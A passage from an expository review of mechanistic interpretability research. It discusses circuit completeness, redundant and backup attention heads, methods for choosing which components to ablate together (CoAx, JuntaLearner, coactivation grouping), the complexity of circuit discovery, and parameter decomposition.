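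Chen and colleagues measure a circuit's completeness by how much removing it damages the rest of the network. By that measure the second circuit is complete, because disabling one input is enough to break the AND gate. But it lacks $A_2$, which the behaviour needs. It would fail the stricter criterion that Wang and colleagues used for the name-completion circuit, because that criterion also requires the circuit to match the network before any further damage. A circuit that contains every relevant part has to be both faithful and complete in Chen and colleagues' sense.

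Their method therefore combines removal and restoration. Let $C(x, \tilde{x})$ be the model's predictions when the circuit's edges carry their values from the clean prompt $x$ and all other edges carry their values from the corrupted prompt $\tilde{x}$. The method looks for the circuit, within a limit on the number of edges, that minimises

$$D\big(G(x)\,\|\,C(x,\tilde{x})\big) + D\big(G(\tilde{x})\,\|\,C(\tilde{x},x)\big).$$

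The first term is small when the circuit alone reproduces the clean answer, so it penalises leaving out an AND input. The second term is small when corrupting only the circuit produces the corrupted answer. If $A_4$ is outside the circuit, it keeps its clean value and the OR gate still returns 1, so the second term penalises leaving it out.

### Tests on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested the combination on GPT-2 small with three tasks: name completion, year completion, and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its subject ("Many girls insulted" should lead to "themselves"). They applied it to three search methods: ACDC; edge attribution patching (EAP), a gradient ranking; and EdgePruning, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. For each method, they compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges.

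Removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model more than removing one of the same size found by removal tests alone. The gap was largest for EAP, which should miss both inputs of an OR gate when it uses removal alone. This is good evidence that the combined search finds additional edges that matter, but some improvement was to be expected because the second term of the objective rewards circuits whose corruption changes the answer, which is nearly what the completeness test measures.

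The circuits also varied less from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits per setting from different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair of circuits differed. For name completion with 1,000 edges, circuits found by removal alone differed by more edges than those found by the combined search:

| Search method | Additional edges that differ, on average |
|---|---|
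| ACDC | 21.8 |
| EAP | 4.7 |
| EdgePruning | 89.6 |

At 5,000 edges the figures rose to 127, 14.5 and 509.5. Chen and colleagues attribute the growth to larger circuits containing more OR gates, but the figures grew roughly in proportion to circuit size. For ACDC the reduction is only 2 to 3% of the circuit's edges. EAP's figure is low, but stable results can also be incomplete, since a method that misses both inputs of every OR gate will miss them every time.

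To label the gates, they ran the removal and restoration searches separately. An edge counts as AND if only the removal search found it, OR if only the restoration search found it, and additive if both did. They then removed one or two edges into the same receiving component and measured the change in KL divergence, repeating this 30 times for each receiver. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage. Removing two additive edges did much more damage than removing one.

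This is the pattern expected from the labels, although the result for single OR edges is partly due to selection, because the removal search had already rejected those edges. The labels also depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the restoration circuit is much smaller, many additive edges look like AND edges, and if it is much larger, many look like OR edges. Chen and colleagues made the circuits equal in size to limit this. But when two circuits are the same size, the number of edges found only in the first must equal the number found only in the second. The nearly equal numbers of AND and OR edges that they report for ACDC may therefore result more from this choice than from the model.

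The name-completion task provides better support for the labels, since the roles of many heads were already known. OR gates mostly received edges from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates mostly received edges from heads with different roles, such as a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head feeding an induction head. Additive gates contributed the most to the output, which fits Mueller's observation that separate causes in networks often have additive effects.

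Faithfulness did not improve for ACDC or EdgePruning, as the theory predicts, because one branch of each OR gate is enough to reproduce the output. It did improve for EAP. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical and that, without a gain in faithfulness, it is "difficult to directly demonstrate" that their circuits are superior.

### Real components and Boolean gates

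As with the name-completion heads, a removal score is $P + J$, where $P$ is the effect of restoring the component and $J$ is its interaction with the rest of the model. The AND network has $P = 0$ and $J = 1$, the OR network has $P = 1$ and $J = -1$, and the additive network has $P = 1$ and $J = 0$. A trained network can have values in between, and real components are rarely as clear-cut as Boolean gates.

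Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates that lose part of the signal. The 70% compensation in the Hydra effect experiments corresponds to $P = 1$ and $J = -0.7$, so removal has an effect of 0.3 and restoration an effect of 1. If the search ignores effects below 0.2, both tests find the component and it counts as additive, but if the threshold is 0.5, only restoration finds it and it counts as part of an OR gate.

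Some arrangements fit none of the three gates, although Chen and colleagues write that any circuit can be represented as a combination of AND, OR and additive gates. If all the contributions are positive, removing a part of such a combination can never increase its output. In the Space Invaders network, however, cutting the self-loop ruined play and then cutting a second connection restored it. In the toy version of that network, $1 - (1-a)b$, removal detects only the self-loop $A$ and restoration detects only the harmful link $B$. Labelling the edges by which test finds them would put $A$ in an AND gate and $B$ in an OR gate, even though the two form a single mechanism that is neither.

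### Contrast and level

The replacement value can also make two tests disagree, even if the components simply add up. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares replacing a component's output with its output on another input, as removal and restoration tests do, with deleting the output altogether. The theory covers an idealised network whose decision depends on the sign of a sum. Each component $i$, which Khemais calls a carrier, adds $c_i(x)$ to the sum on input $x$. On input $B$, the two interventions change the sum by

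$$\text{swap: } c_i(A) - c_i(B), \qquad \text{delete: } -c_i(B).$$

Swapping therefore measures how much the component's contribution differs between the two inputs, while deleting measures its contribution on one of them. Suppose two carriers each contribute +2 on input $A$ and −1 on input $B$, so their sum is +4 on $A$ and −2 on $B$.

| Intervention on input B | Carrier 1 | Carrier 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
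| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Swap carrier 1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Delete carrier 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Swapping either carrier flips the decision, but deleting either one does not. No component in this network compensates for the deletion, though an experimenter who saw both results might suspect that one did. Deletion can also flip a decision that swapping leaves unchanged. If a carrier contributes −3 on both inputs while the rest of the network contributes +2 on $B$ and +5 on $A$, swapping the carrier changes nothing, but deleting it moves the sum on $B$ from −1 to +2.

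Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained to look up a value by its key. A marker showed whether the displayed key was the real one or a scrambled version that the network first had to decode. In one network, swapping the output of the first MLP layer flipped 85% of the answers. After Khemais deleted the relevant part of that layer's output by editing its weights, the network still answered 57% of the scrambled-key questions correctly. Khemais proves that, for a single component, editing the weights has exactly the same effect as making the corresponding change to the component's output, so the use of weight edits doesn't explain the difference.

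In another of these networks, enlarging a deletion reversed its effect. Deleting part of one head's output made the network decode 93% of the real keys as if they were scrambled, but it still handled 96.3% of the scrambled keys correctly. When Khemais also deleted part of the output of the MLP layer in the same block, the network read 97.7% of the scrambled keys literally and answered 99.7% of the real-key questions correctly. Taken separately, the two results would suggest different accounts of what the head does.

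The idealised model assumes that deleting one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged, which is false whenever an MLP layer reads the output of a deleted head. Khemais measured the resulting error for 39 deletions in five networks. The larger the error, the worse the idealised model predicted the network's answers, with a rank correlation of −0.83. In the first 14 deletions, the predictions seemed trustworthy when the error was below a clear cut-off, but this cut-off failed on the other 25. The distinction between contrast and level is arithmetic, so it applies to any sum. But all five networks are tiny, with four layers and a vocabulary of ten symbols, so these experiments can't show how often the distinction changes the conclusion in a large language model.

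### The difficulty of finding minimal and complete circuits

A search that tests one component at a time can also keep parts the behaviour doesn't need. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a network that combines six components by exclusive-or, which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its output always equals $x_2$. Component $v_1$ equals $x_2$, both $v_2$ and $v_3$ equal $x_1$, both $v_4$ and $v_5$ equal the exclusive-or of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $v_6$ is always 0. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, all of which require the circuit to be faithful:

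| Grade | Further requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_6$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

In the circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$, removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone gives wrong answers, so both look essential. But removing both leaves $v_1$, which always gives the right answer, because $v_2$ and $v_3$ only cancel each other. Testing one component at a time therefore overstates the importance of $v_2$ and $v_3$, although it understates the importance of components in the OR network.

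Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass reaches a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, and that repeating the passes until no single component can be removed produces a locally minimal one. With $n$ components, the repeated passes take at most on the order of $n^2$ tests. A locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful, but exclusive-or and harmful components both violate that condition. Even the strongest grade of minimality doesn't make a circuit complete, because a minimal circuit for an OR gate must leave out one of the branches.

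Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard such searches are in the worst case. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of layers of neurons, which also form part of every transformer. The results below are for reproducing or changing the output on a single input:

| Problem | Difficulty |
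|---|---|
| Find a faithful circuit of at most a given size | NP-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of at most a given size | NP-complete |
| Find a group of at most a given size whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| Find a group of at most a given size that shares a neuron with every faithful circuit | NP-hard |
| Check that no removal of up to $k$ neurons from a given set changes the output | coNP-complete |
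| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Polynomial time |

No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard or coNP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Most computer scientists think none exists. The fourth problem in the table is close to finding a complete circuit in Chen and colleagues' sense. In the OR network, each input alone is a faithful circuit, so a group that overlaps with both circuits must contain both inputs.

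The search remains hard even for shallow networks, and even when a circuit close to the smallest size would be enough, since Adolfi and colleagues prove that the standard kinds of approximation are intractable too. Requiring a circuit to match the network on every possible input makes the first problem harder still. They argue that ACDC often finds interesting circuits because it is suited to the quasi-minimal problem, which is easy. This would also explain why ACDC's circuits can contain superfluous parts and fail on inputs outside the test set.

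These are worst-case results. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They also point out that most of the single-input problems can be translated into satisfiability problems, which existing solvers often handle well in practice.

Checking for redundancy becomes feasible when the experimenter already has a short list of candidate components, because the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the length of the list rather than the size of the network. The three name movers and eight backups in GPT-2 small, for example, have only 2,048 combinations, so an experimenter could test them all. Such a test would still miss any backup that is not on the list.

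## Choosing which parts to remove together

An experimenter who wants to remove GPT-2 small's three name movers together with their eight backups must first find the backups. The model's other 141 heads form about 3.2 trillion groups of eight, too many to test one by one, so the experimenter needs a faster way to choose a group. Wang and colleagues could look for the backups because they already had a detailed account of the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that a search guided by such hypotheses does not scale. Aghilar and colleagues scored all 325 pairs among the circuit's 26 heads, but this required already knowing which 26 heads were in the circuit.

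### Ranking heads by how much their effect grows

Conditional co-ablation (CoAx) starts from a group $S$ that the experimenter already knows and looks for components that matter more once $S$ has gone. Gong and colleagues run it in five steps:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and save the logits for the whole vocabulary.
2. Disable each candidate alone and measure how far the logits move.
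3. Disable all of $S$ together and save the new logits as a second reference.
4. With $S$ still disabled, disable each candidate in turn and measure how far the logits move from the second reference.
5. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

If $z_M$ stands for the logits after disabling the set $M$, the score of candidate $u$ is

$$g_u = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}),$$

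where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of a change. CoAx takes the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weights each word by the probability that the intact model gives it, and averages over the prompts. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" 80% and "John" 20%. A removal that lowers only Mary's logit by 1 has a size of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. A removal that lowers both logits by 1 has a size of 0, because it leaves the probabilities as they were.

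With $n$ candidates, the method needs $2n + 2$ passes through the prompts, or 284 for GPT-2 small. That took 5.7 seconds on one graphics processor with 48 prompts. It took six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

Computing the score doesn't require a right answer, but the score also doesn't distinguish heads that help from heads that harm. It measures how much a head's effect grows, so it will tend to miss a head that repairs damage by ceasing to oppose the answer. For example, when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers, negative name mover 10.7 responded more strongly than any backup, but its effect shrank in magnitude, so a ranking by growth would probably put it near the bottom.

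### What the intact network can't reveal

Gong and colleagues' proof that intact-network scores can fail uses a network with the output

$$q + (1-q)\,b,$$

where $q$ is 1 while $S$ works and 0 once it is disabled, and $b$ is the output of a backup, normally 1. Another component also outputs 1, but nothing reads it.

| Measurement | Backup | Irrelevant component |
|---|---|---|
| Its output in the intact network | 1 | 1 |
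| Gradient in the intact network | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing it while $S$ works | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing it after $S$ | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row distinguishes the two components. The proof applies only to a backup that has no effect at all while $S$ works, and to scores built from these three measurements of one component. It doesn't rule out evidence from the weights, attention patterns or correlations between components.

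A single test with $S$ disabled also takes the place of many tests of combinations. In the notation of the first section, the effect of $u$ after $S$ has gone is $E(S \cup \{u\}) - E(S)$. The first term is the sum of all the single effects and interactions within $S$ and $u$ together, and the second is the sum of those within $S$. Subtracting leaves only the terms that involve $u$. If $S$ consists of $A$ and $B$,

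$$E(ABu) - E(AB) = E(u) + I(A,u) + I(B,u) + I(A,B,u).$$

When $S$ is the three name movers, the test adds up seven interactions: three between pairs of heads, three among triples and one among all four heads. It gives only their total, so interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

The three-component OR network, whose only interaction is among all three components, shows why the higher interactions can matter. If $S$ contains $A$ and $B$, disabling $C$ as well has an effect of 1, so CoAx finds $C$. If $S$ contains only $A$, disabling either $B$ or $C$ has no effect because the other is enough, so CoAx finds neither.

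### Recovering the labelled backups

Gong and colleagues gave CoAx the name movers as $S$ and checked how highly it ranked the eight labelled backups among the remaining 141 heads. They report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. CoAx scored 0.941, so it ranked the backup higher in about 1,001 of the 1,064 possible pairs.

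Among the methods that use only the intact network, a corrected gradient method by Kramár and colleagues scored highest, at 0.665, and single ablation scored 0.603. Ranking heads by the size of their effect after the name movers were removed, without subtracting their earlier effect, gave 0.758. Applying the same subtraction to the gradient method raised its score to 0.938, so most of the gain comes from comparing the network before and after the removal, however the effects are measured. Adding up only the pair interactions took twice as many runs and gave 0.927, which suggests that interactions among three or more heads contribute little in this circuit.

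The ranking has an AUC of 0.941 but still contains many errors near the top. Only four of the first eight heads were labelled backups, though a random ranking would average fewer than one. Of the first twenty heads, six were labelled backups.

The labels also favour the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the backups by their direct effects after removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore drew up a second list without removing anything, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and copy names but add little to the answer. They found five, three of which were labelled backups. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list, which answers the concern about circularity. The second list also means that researchers can find likely backups in the intact model if they know what to look for. Measuring how strongly each head attends to the right name was enough on its own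 to give an AUC of 0.96 on the original labels.

Gong and colleagues checked that the ranking depends on which heads they removed, and not just on how much damage the removal did. They scored 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, effect on the logit difference and effect on the output as a whole. With these sets as $S$, the AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. With the S-inhibition heads, it was 0.69. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74, but leaving out some name movers did not lower it, since one of them alone gave 0.94.

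The result also can't be explained by normalisation inflating the effects of late heads, since holding the normalisation divisors at their values from the intact model raised the AUC to 0.983. Nor can it be explained by all eight backups being in the last three layers, since CoAx still scored 0.909 when only heads from those layers were candidates.

### Whether the chosen heads do the backups' work

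Gong and colleagues ran three further tests on the top eight heads from each method, because agreement with the labels doesn't show that the heads repair anything. In the freezing test, they removed the name movers, held the eight heads at their intact outputs so that these heads could not respond, and recorded how much further the logit difference fell. In the incompleteness test, they compared how much the full model and a circuit each lose when the name movers are removed. The gap between these losses is 0.47 for a circuit without backups, and the table shows the gap after adding the eight heads. In the last test, they removed the name movers with the eight heads, then with the labelled backups instead, and measured how far apart the two resulting logit differences were on the average prompt.

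| How the eight heads were chosen | Labelled backups among them | Further loss when frozen | Incompleteness | Distance from the labelled removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth (CoAx) | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Effect after removal only | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Activity alongside the name movers | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| Corrected gradient | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
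| The labels themselves | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |

CoAx does well on all three tests but ranks first only on the last. Freezing its heads lowers performance by 0.90, so they do respond to the loss of the name movers, and their response helps the model. Freezing the heads that are usually active alongside the name movers lowers performance by twice as much, probably because this group includes the negative name movers, which attend to the same name. Freezing them would keep them suppressing "Mary" at full strength.

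The incompleteness result is encouraging, but it covers only one of the many removals that Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion requires. Heads with large effects after the removal reduce the gap even more, although only one of them is a labelled backup. Gong and colleagues write that the CoAx set "closely matches" the labelled one on the last test. That seems generous, since the average distance is 0.99, compared with 1.24 for random heads, and removing all the labelled heads lowers the logit difference by only 1.30.

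### Other mechanisms and models

Nobody has labelled backups for other circuits, so Gong and colleagues used the freezing test to measure how much repair each head in GPT-2 small carries out after a group of heads is removed. They tested four groups with three kinds of prompt each and compared the results with the CoAx ranking. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. It was about 0.2 for the name movers and the induction heads, 0.07 for the S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for the duplicate-token heads. Most heads probably repair very little, so noise in their order may lower the correlation. Even so, the result gives little reason to trust any one head's position in the CoAx ranking.

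The last test used eight models from six families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. Each model had to predict a random sequence of tokens the second time it appeared, a task that relies on induction heads. For each method in turn, Gong and colleagues removed the model's four strongest induction heads plus ten more chosen by that method, and compared the damage with that from removing the same four plus ten random heads.

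CoAx beat random heads in all eight models, by factors from 1.9 to 22.5. In five of the eight, it also beat removing the next ten induction heads. Averaged over the families, its factor was 6.70, compared with 6.86 for the corrected gradient method, which uses no measurements from the damaged model. CoAx's large advantage in GPT-2 small doesn't carry over to this test. This may be because any heads whose removal does damage score well, and removing heads that already matter in the intact model is likely to do damage.

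### When nobody knows the first component

CoAx needs $S$ as an input, and Gong and colleagues treat finding it as a separate problem. For the name movers, direct effects on the logits identified $S$. But if several unknown components can each do a job alone, single ablation scores them all at zero, leaving the experimenter no basis for choosing $S$. Guessing is also risky, because the wrong sets performed poorly.

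Ahmad and colleagues found that weights can help identify which later units respond to a known one. They measured how closely the direction a unit writes to the residual stream aligns with the directions later units read. Across 81 later units in four models, this alignment had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how strongly each unit responded when they changed the first unit's signal. Alignment doesn't predict whether the response helps or harms, and it correlates with a unit's ordinary importance about as strongly as with its response. The method also needs a known unit to start from. Ahmad and colleagues found theirs by testing their truth-related units one at a time, which works only if some unit matters by itself.

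*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) does without the starting point and learns which groups to remove by trial and error. Its program, JuntaLearner, gives every head an adjustable score. At each step it draws several groups at random, favouring heads with high scores, and replaces their outputs with those from another prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that groups whose replacement does damage are more likely to be drawn. The groups start large and shrink, so heads that matter only in combination can show an effect before the program has to tell them apart.

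JuntaLearner can also hold some later heads at their normal outputs while it removes a group. This keeps a dormant backup from becoming active and hiding the main component's effect. It doesn't help when two heads are both active in the normal run, because the one held at its normal output still supplies the answer. To reveal their effect, the program has to select both for the same group.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in each of three models. They measured what share of the damage from removing every head also occurs when only the top few are removed, with extra weight on the smallest groups. JuntaLearner scored 0.65 with one setting per model and 0.67 with the best setting for each task, compared with 0.64 for exact single-head removal tests.

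Learning from groups therefore gained very little over testing heads one at a time. The 0.67 is also biased upward, because the settings were chosen using the same measure that is reported. Starting with large groups did give better results in all three models than training on single heads throughout, so the groups carry some information. Holding later heads in place lowered the scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B.

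The method's practical advantage is speed on large models, because the compute it needs doesn't depend on the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for the single-head tests. On the two smaller models, training took longer than testing every head individually.

### Proposing groups by joint activity

Another approach is to group components that tend to be active at the same time, which requires no removals until the groups are tested. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used this approach on features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The features came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features out of thousands.

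For each prompt, such as a question about the capital of China, Deng and colleagues kept the five most active features at each token in every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity over the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and dropped features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. Each connected set of the remaining features became a group. Usually only two or three groups per prompt had much effect on the answer when set to zero.

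They then disabled one group and amplified another. With the China group disabled and the Nigeria group amplified, the model answered questions about China as if they were about Nigeria. Across all countries, these swaps worked 96% of the time, compared with 83% when they changed only the most influential feature of each group. Swapping both the country and the kind of fact worked 90% of the time with groups and 75% with single features. For verb forms, swapping the verb worked only 48% of the time, and swapping both parts worked 19% of the time.

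The groups also differed in how specific they were. Gemma normally answered every question in the three tasks correctly. The table gives its accuracy after Deng and colleagues disabled groups from one task, leaving out questions that the disabled groups were meant to affect:

| Groups disabled | Country facts | Translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
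| Verb forms | 73% | 64% | 63% |

Besides using joint activity, Deng and colleagues selected and merged the groups by hand, with different rules for different tasks, partly by looking at what happened when they disabled them. The correlations also come from single short prompts, so any two features that respond only to the word "China" will correlate almost perfectly, whatever each contributes to the answer. The swaps show that a group as a whole can change an answer, but not whether its members replace one another or depend on one another.

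### Testing the proposed groups

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, treats a group found this way as a hypothesis. Xu recorded how sharply each head focused its attention on 2,000 texts, marked each head as above or below its own median on each text, and grouped heads whose marks predicted one another. Xu then zeroed one group per test and compared the damage with that from five random groups of the same size. The table shows the change in loss, where a positive number means worse predictions:

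| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average for random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, texts used to find the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| OLMoE, other natural text | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

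Xu counts the first four results as successes, one of them weak. The clearest is OLMo 1B on natural text, where accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%. On the artificial sequences, removing five heads from OLMo's first layer did as much damage as removing all 16, but the model got only 1% of those sequences right to begin with. Xu also used existing labels of the heads' roles to decide how many groups to form and which one to test, so joint activity alone did not determine which heads were removed.

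The Pythia result on natural text is weaker than Xu suggests. The right word's logit fell by 3.00 while the loss rose by only 0.05, and Xu takes this as a sign that later layers rebuilt most of the lost contribution. But the loss is the overall level of the logits minus the right word's logit, so the overall level must have fallen by 2.95. Nearly all of the drop was therefore shared with the competing words, and a shared shift doesn't change the probabilities. CoAx's measure of size would have ignored that shift. The removal did some harm, since accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%.

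In OLMoE, the model built from expert subnetworks, Xu found no structure when grouping heads over all the natural text. Xu then sorted the texts by which experts they used and found a group of heads in one batch that stood out clearly from what random batches produced. Removing that group lowered the loss, especially on texts outside the batch. Heads can evidently have a real pattern of joint activity without being useful.

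Like joint activity, a head's attention pattern is easy to measure but can mislead. Xu also removed heads at earlier stages of training. After 2 billion tokens, OLMo 1B already relied on the heads that would later attend to the first token of the text, although they hardly attended to it yet. In Pythia 1B after 1 billion tokens, some heads already attended sharply to the previous token, but removing them did no harm.

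### Active together without being substitutes

According to Xu, heads might be active together because they carry out a function jointly, because they respond to the same input while contributing little, or because they add a similar signal that the rest of the network cancels. Only some of the heads that carry out a function jointly can stand in for each other.

Grouping components by activity should find two copies that work at the same time, because they will be active together. A fully dormant backup is inactive whenever the main component works, so on ordinary text there is no backup activity to correlate. The backups in GPT-2 small fall between these cases, because they read the right name even while they contribute little. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93. Part of this score reflected depth, since late heads tend to be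 active together. When only heads in the last three layers were ranked, the AUC fell to 0.776, while CoAx still reached 0.909.

Components in a chain are also active together, since each passes a signal to the next, but removing one makes the others useless. Components that oppose each other, like the name movers and the negative name movers, can be active together as well. The result of removing a chain or an opposing pair means something quite different from the result of removing two copies, so the experimenter has to measure the effect of removing each component alone as well as the effect of removing them together.

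*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a case in which two similar heads do not substitute for each other. The network is a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collider experiments. Its circuit has six heads, few enough to remove all 15 pairs. One pair in the first layer, which the paper calls the most redundant, had very similar vectors. Removing both heads lowered the logit difference by 0.732, while the drops from removing each head alone added up to 2.244. If the heads were substitutes, removing either one alone would have had little effect, and removing both would have had a larger one. Instead, removing at least one of them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.12 or more, and removing the other as well reversed part of that drop.

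## Parameter decomposition: learning which parts to remove

Most of the tests described so far remove neurons, heads or layers. The network's designers chose these units, and training doesn't necessarily give each one a separate function. If a function is spread thinly across many heads that also serve other functions, removing one head removes a small part of several functions and may not visibly damage any of them. This null result comes from the choice of unit and can occur even when no head is a backup for another.

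Parameter decomposition tries to find better units to ablate by splitting a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. It trains the pieces so that, on any given input, disabling most of them at once leaves the output unchanged. The same training run identifies both the pieces and which of them are needed for each input.

### Two neurons and two functions

Suppose a network reports two properties of a text. Input $x_1$ is 1 if the text is in French, input $x_2$ is 1 if it contains computer code, and both are otherwise 0. Two neurons compute $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the outputs are $y_1 = (h_1 + h_2)/2$ and $y_2 = (h_1 - h_2)/2$. So $y_1$ always equals $x_1$, and $y_2$ always equals $x_2$. The incoming weights split into two pieces:

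$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first piece carries the French signal to both neurons, and the second carries the code signal to both. The table shows what happens to texts that have only one of the properties:

| Disabled | $y_1$ for a French text | $y_2$ for a text with code |
|---|---|---|
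| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both neurons | 0 | 0 |
| Piece 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Piece 2 | 1 | 0 |

If a property counts as detected when its output exceeds 0.4, removing either neuron alone causes no missed detections, while removing both loses every detection. The neurons aren't copies of each other, although this result resembles the OR network's. Each neuron carries half of both signals, and removing one also shifts the other output by 0.5. Removing the first piece stops the network from detecting French but leaves its detection of code intact.

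Splitting the matrix by neuron, one row each, also gives two pieces that add up to the original. A text with only one property needs both rows but only one of the pieces above, so training that rewards needing few pieces per input favors the pieces above. If French and code always occurred together, the second neuron would always receive $1 - 1 = 0$. Every relevant text would then need only the first row but both of the pieces above, so the same training would favor the split by neuron. The best pieces therefore depend on the inputs as well as the weights.

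### How the training works

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the latest version, which they developed mainly at the research company Goodfire. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Each piece $U_c V_c^{\top}$ reads the incoming activity along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along one direction, $U_c$. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, because networks can represent more features than they have neurons. The remainder $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the pieces don't reproduce.

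A second network estimates which pieces an input needs. It reads the original network's internal activity and gives every piece, at every position in the text, an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The training then tests this estimate by running the original network with each piece at strength

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with importance 0 can take any strength, including none, and one with importance 0.3 never drops below 0.3. If the estimate is right, the predictions should stay the same for every choice of the $r_c$.

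Nobody can test every choice, so Bushnaq and colleagues use two kinds of sample. One draws each $r_c$ at random. The other uses an optimiser, the adversary, to search for the values that do the most damage. The training minimises a weighted sum of five quantities:

| Quantity | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Size of the remainder $\Delta$ | The pieces add up to the original weights |
| Change in predictions under random strengths | Unneeded pieces are removable in typical combinations |
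| Change in predictions under adversarial strengths | They are removable in harmful combinations too |
| Total importance | Each input needs few pieces |
| An extra charge for pieces needed often | Unrelated functions get separate pieces |

The extra penalty grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often a piece is needed, so one piece needed on half of all inputs is penalized more than two pieces each needed on a quarter.

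A useless decomposition could pass the simpler test of disabling all the unneeded pieces together. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate piece for every training text, each built to give the right output for that text alone. Keeping only the matching piece would reproduce the network's output perfectly, but the pieces would be a lookup table with no relation to how the network works. The stricter test leaves some of the other pieces on, and this decomposition fails it because those pieces interfere. The stricter test also catches two pieces that cancel each other, as in the exclusive-or example of Hadad and colleagues. Removing both changes nothing but removing one does, so both count as needed.

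Random strengths alone were too weak a test. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, an optimiser could find removals of supposedly unneeded pieces that made the predictions worse than random guessing. One likely reason is that thousands of independent random strengths average about a half, so random tests almost never remove nearly everything at once. Adding the adversary helped most when the strengths were low.

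### Toy networks with known mechanisms

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025) as attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each piece was a set of weights for the whole network, so a single piece could span several layers. They estimated each piece's contribution from gradients, kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring pieces, and trained those to reproduce the original output on their own. A further penalty favoured pieces that used few directions and few layers.

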